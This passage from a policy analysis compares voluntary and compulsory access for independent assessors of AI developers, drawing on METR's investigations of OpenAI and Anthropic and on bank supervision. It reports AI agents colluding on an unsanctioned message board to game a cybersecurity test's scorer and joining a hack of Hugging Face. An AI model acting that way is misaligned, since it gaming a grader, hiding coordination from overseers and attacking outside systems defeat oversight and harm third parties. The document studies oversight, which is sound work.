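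After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI agreed to a much shorter visit, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the report's opening statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions, except those noted in the report.

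Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, describes the material in a summary published under the same title. OpenAI arranged conversations with staff and supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote while working. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat in a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

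The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. Greenblatt reports that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using such message boards during training since May. The agreement also excluded those events, although a culture assessor would want to know who noticed the boards in May, whom that person told and why the boards still existed in July.

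| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Three people, six days on the premises |
| Main material | Internal data and a private risk report | About 1,300 agent transcripts |
| Contact with staff | About fifteen interviews | Conversations that OpenAI arranged |
| Redactions | Most of the most informative evidence | Nothing else important, except where noted |
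| Conduct of managers and staff | Not the subject | Outside the agreed scope |

The two cases suggest that the amount of redaction is a poor measure of how useful voluntary access is. OpenAI removed far less from the published report than Anthropic did, but it had agreed beforehand to a narrower set of questions.

### What a company controls when access is voluntary

A company that admits assessors by agreement can set different terms each time for the subject, the length of the visit and publication. METR worked under two sets of terms with Anthropic in the same autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Five days before the review appeared,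 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. These terms are clearly better, but Anthropic granted them and can presumably replace them with worse ones.

One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong made a similar criticism of the OpenAI investigation, arguing that nobody should call it independent because OpenAI could redact the report and METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when their data proved inadequate. The first reader goes too far, since METR disclosed the limits and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But an assessor who hopes to return has a reason to be tactful, and outsiders cannot tell how much this affects a report. In 2025, after reviewing an earlier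 Anthropic report, METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

A company that grants access voluntarily may also cover some of the assessor's costs. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts, at OpenAI's expense, as a LessWrong reader noted. An assessor working without the company's consent would need its own budget for this.

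Voluntary access can reach companies that resist regulation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from agents used inside AI companies. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, took part alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Other developers stay outside such arrangements. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Testing a published model this way does not show outsiders how its developer makes decisions.

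Developers can also be slow to provide the access they promise. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given Britain's AI institute that access. The agreement did have some effect, since the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, but the companies decided when to provide access.

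### Whether a power in reserve makes cooperation fuller

Regulators can combine voluntary requests with compulsory powers. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators achieve most by starting with persuasion, as long as companies know that severe measures are available if persuasion fails. On this view, a power to demand information has most of its effect without being used, because a company that knows it can be forced to hand over a document has little to gain from refusing a request for it.

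Bank supervision largely fits this description. Examiners usually ask for what they want and get it, and DNB opens its culture assessments with a conversation. The Commonwealth Bank voluntarily produced its documents for an inquiry set up by its supervisor. The supervisor chose the subject of that inquiry, whereas OpenAI and METR had to agree on one. Being able to choose the subject may be the main practical benefit of holding a power in reserve, because a company that cannot refuse altogether is poorly placed to exclude awkward questions.

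This evidence has two weaknesses. Every large bank has a supervisor with extensive powers, so nobody can observe how banks would behave without one. Supervisors also control other things that banks want. A poor rating from US examiners can stop a bank from merging or opening new branches, and it raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums. Banks may therefore cooperate to protect their rating, and the legal power to demand records may contribute fairly little to their cooperation. The AI Office has no ratings or licences to offer, so its information powers might produce less cooperation than the same powers do in banking.

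Companies may still be dishonest with a regulator that holds compulsory powers in reserve. Rabobank's Californian subsidiary, for example, deceived its examiners. Some regulators use compulsion routinely, and Britain's FCA normally compels even willing witnesses.

The AI Office's experience is too short to show whether having compulsory powers makes developers more forthcoming voluntarily. The Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily insufficient and then used its powers, which suggests that having those powers had not been enough to get full answers. But the powers were only weeks old, and neither company had seen the Office use them. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, developers should become more forthcoming with documents than with interviews about models, because the Office can demand the documents but not the interviews.

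METR's work could also make formal requests more precise. Its table of redacted evidence gives the AI Office an idea of what Anthropic holds, and the Office could request the unredacted material under Article 91 if it needed it to assess compliance. Anthropic's reason for the redactions would be much weaker against officials who are bound to keep trade secrets. But developers might respond by showing METR less, or by refusing to let it describe what it saw. The Office should probably save such requests for evidence it could not get voluntarily.

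### What researchers have asked for

In 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulators of frontier AI may need more than voluntary access, including authority to request information for an investigation, visit sites, and require audits against established safety and risk-management frameworks. They cited the EU's rules on data protection and on managers of investment funds as examples of laws that give regulators powers to visit sites. They also suggested duties to report serious accidents and protection for whistleblowers, and discussed licences for the most dangerous activities. They warned that premature or badly targeted rules could hold back innovation, including research on safety.

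Much of the disagreement since then has been about how detailed the rules should be. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended starting with broad principles, because the science was young and companies knew more than regulators. They made an exception for reporting, where they wanted specific duties because companies protecting their intellectual property may disclose too little. They also insisted that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply the principles. A rule such as "promote a healthy risk culture" leaves nearly everything to the company's judgement, so a regulator can enforce it only by examining how the company used that judgement.

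*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An independent reviewer would check each one before it went to the board or a regulator. Critics in other industries object that safety cases can create false confidence, because a good one is hard to write and review. A safety case also concerns a system rather than the people who built it, so a culture assessor might learn more from the reviewer's objections and the company's replies than from the finished argument.

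After the incidents of 2026, METR called for developers to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and examine the most serious cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations, or at least review them. Investigators would mainly try to establish what motivated the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. METR's broader proposal for voluntary assessments covers incident analysis, whether agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI speeds up research. Neither proposal treats the developer's culture as a separate subject.

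| Request | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to request information | Anderljung and colleagues | In force in the EU for models and some AI systems |
| Site visits | Anderljung and colleagues | In the EU for some AI systems; in South Korea after a suspicion or complaint |
| Audits against safety frameworks | Anderljung and colleagues | Not required of model developers by the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
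| Reports of serious incidents | Anderljung and colleagues | In force in the EU and California; in New York from January 2027 |
| Interviews with developers' staff | Wasil and colleagues | In the EU, only during inspections of AI systems |
| Independently reviewed safety cases | Buhl and colleagues | Partly reflected in the model reports that signatories of the EU code send to the AI Office |
| Independent investigations of agents' misbehaviour | METR | Voluntary |

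Legislators have most readily adopted requests that a company can meet by providing a document. Requests that would let an outsider speak with employees in person have only partly become law.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdict. Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation, gives three reasons: other companies could copy practices that work, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge whether the investigators had done a good job. This argument is persuasive for transcripts of AI agents but much less so for interviews with staff, who would speak less freely if they expected to read their own words in a report. A culture assessor could publish the questions, the number of people interviewed and the survey results, as the Irish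 and Australian reviews did, and keep individual answers private.

One LessWrong reader asked for legislation that would give investigators access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) after a plane crash. The NTSB can enter premises and subpoena witnesses and records. It cannot fine anyone, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. An equivalent body for AI could have asked OpenAI's managers about the May 2026 message boards even if the company didn't want the question included. But the NTSB normally begins work after an accident, while a bank supervisor assesses culture to try to prevent one.
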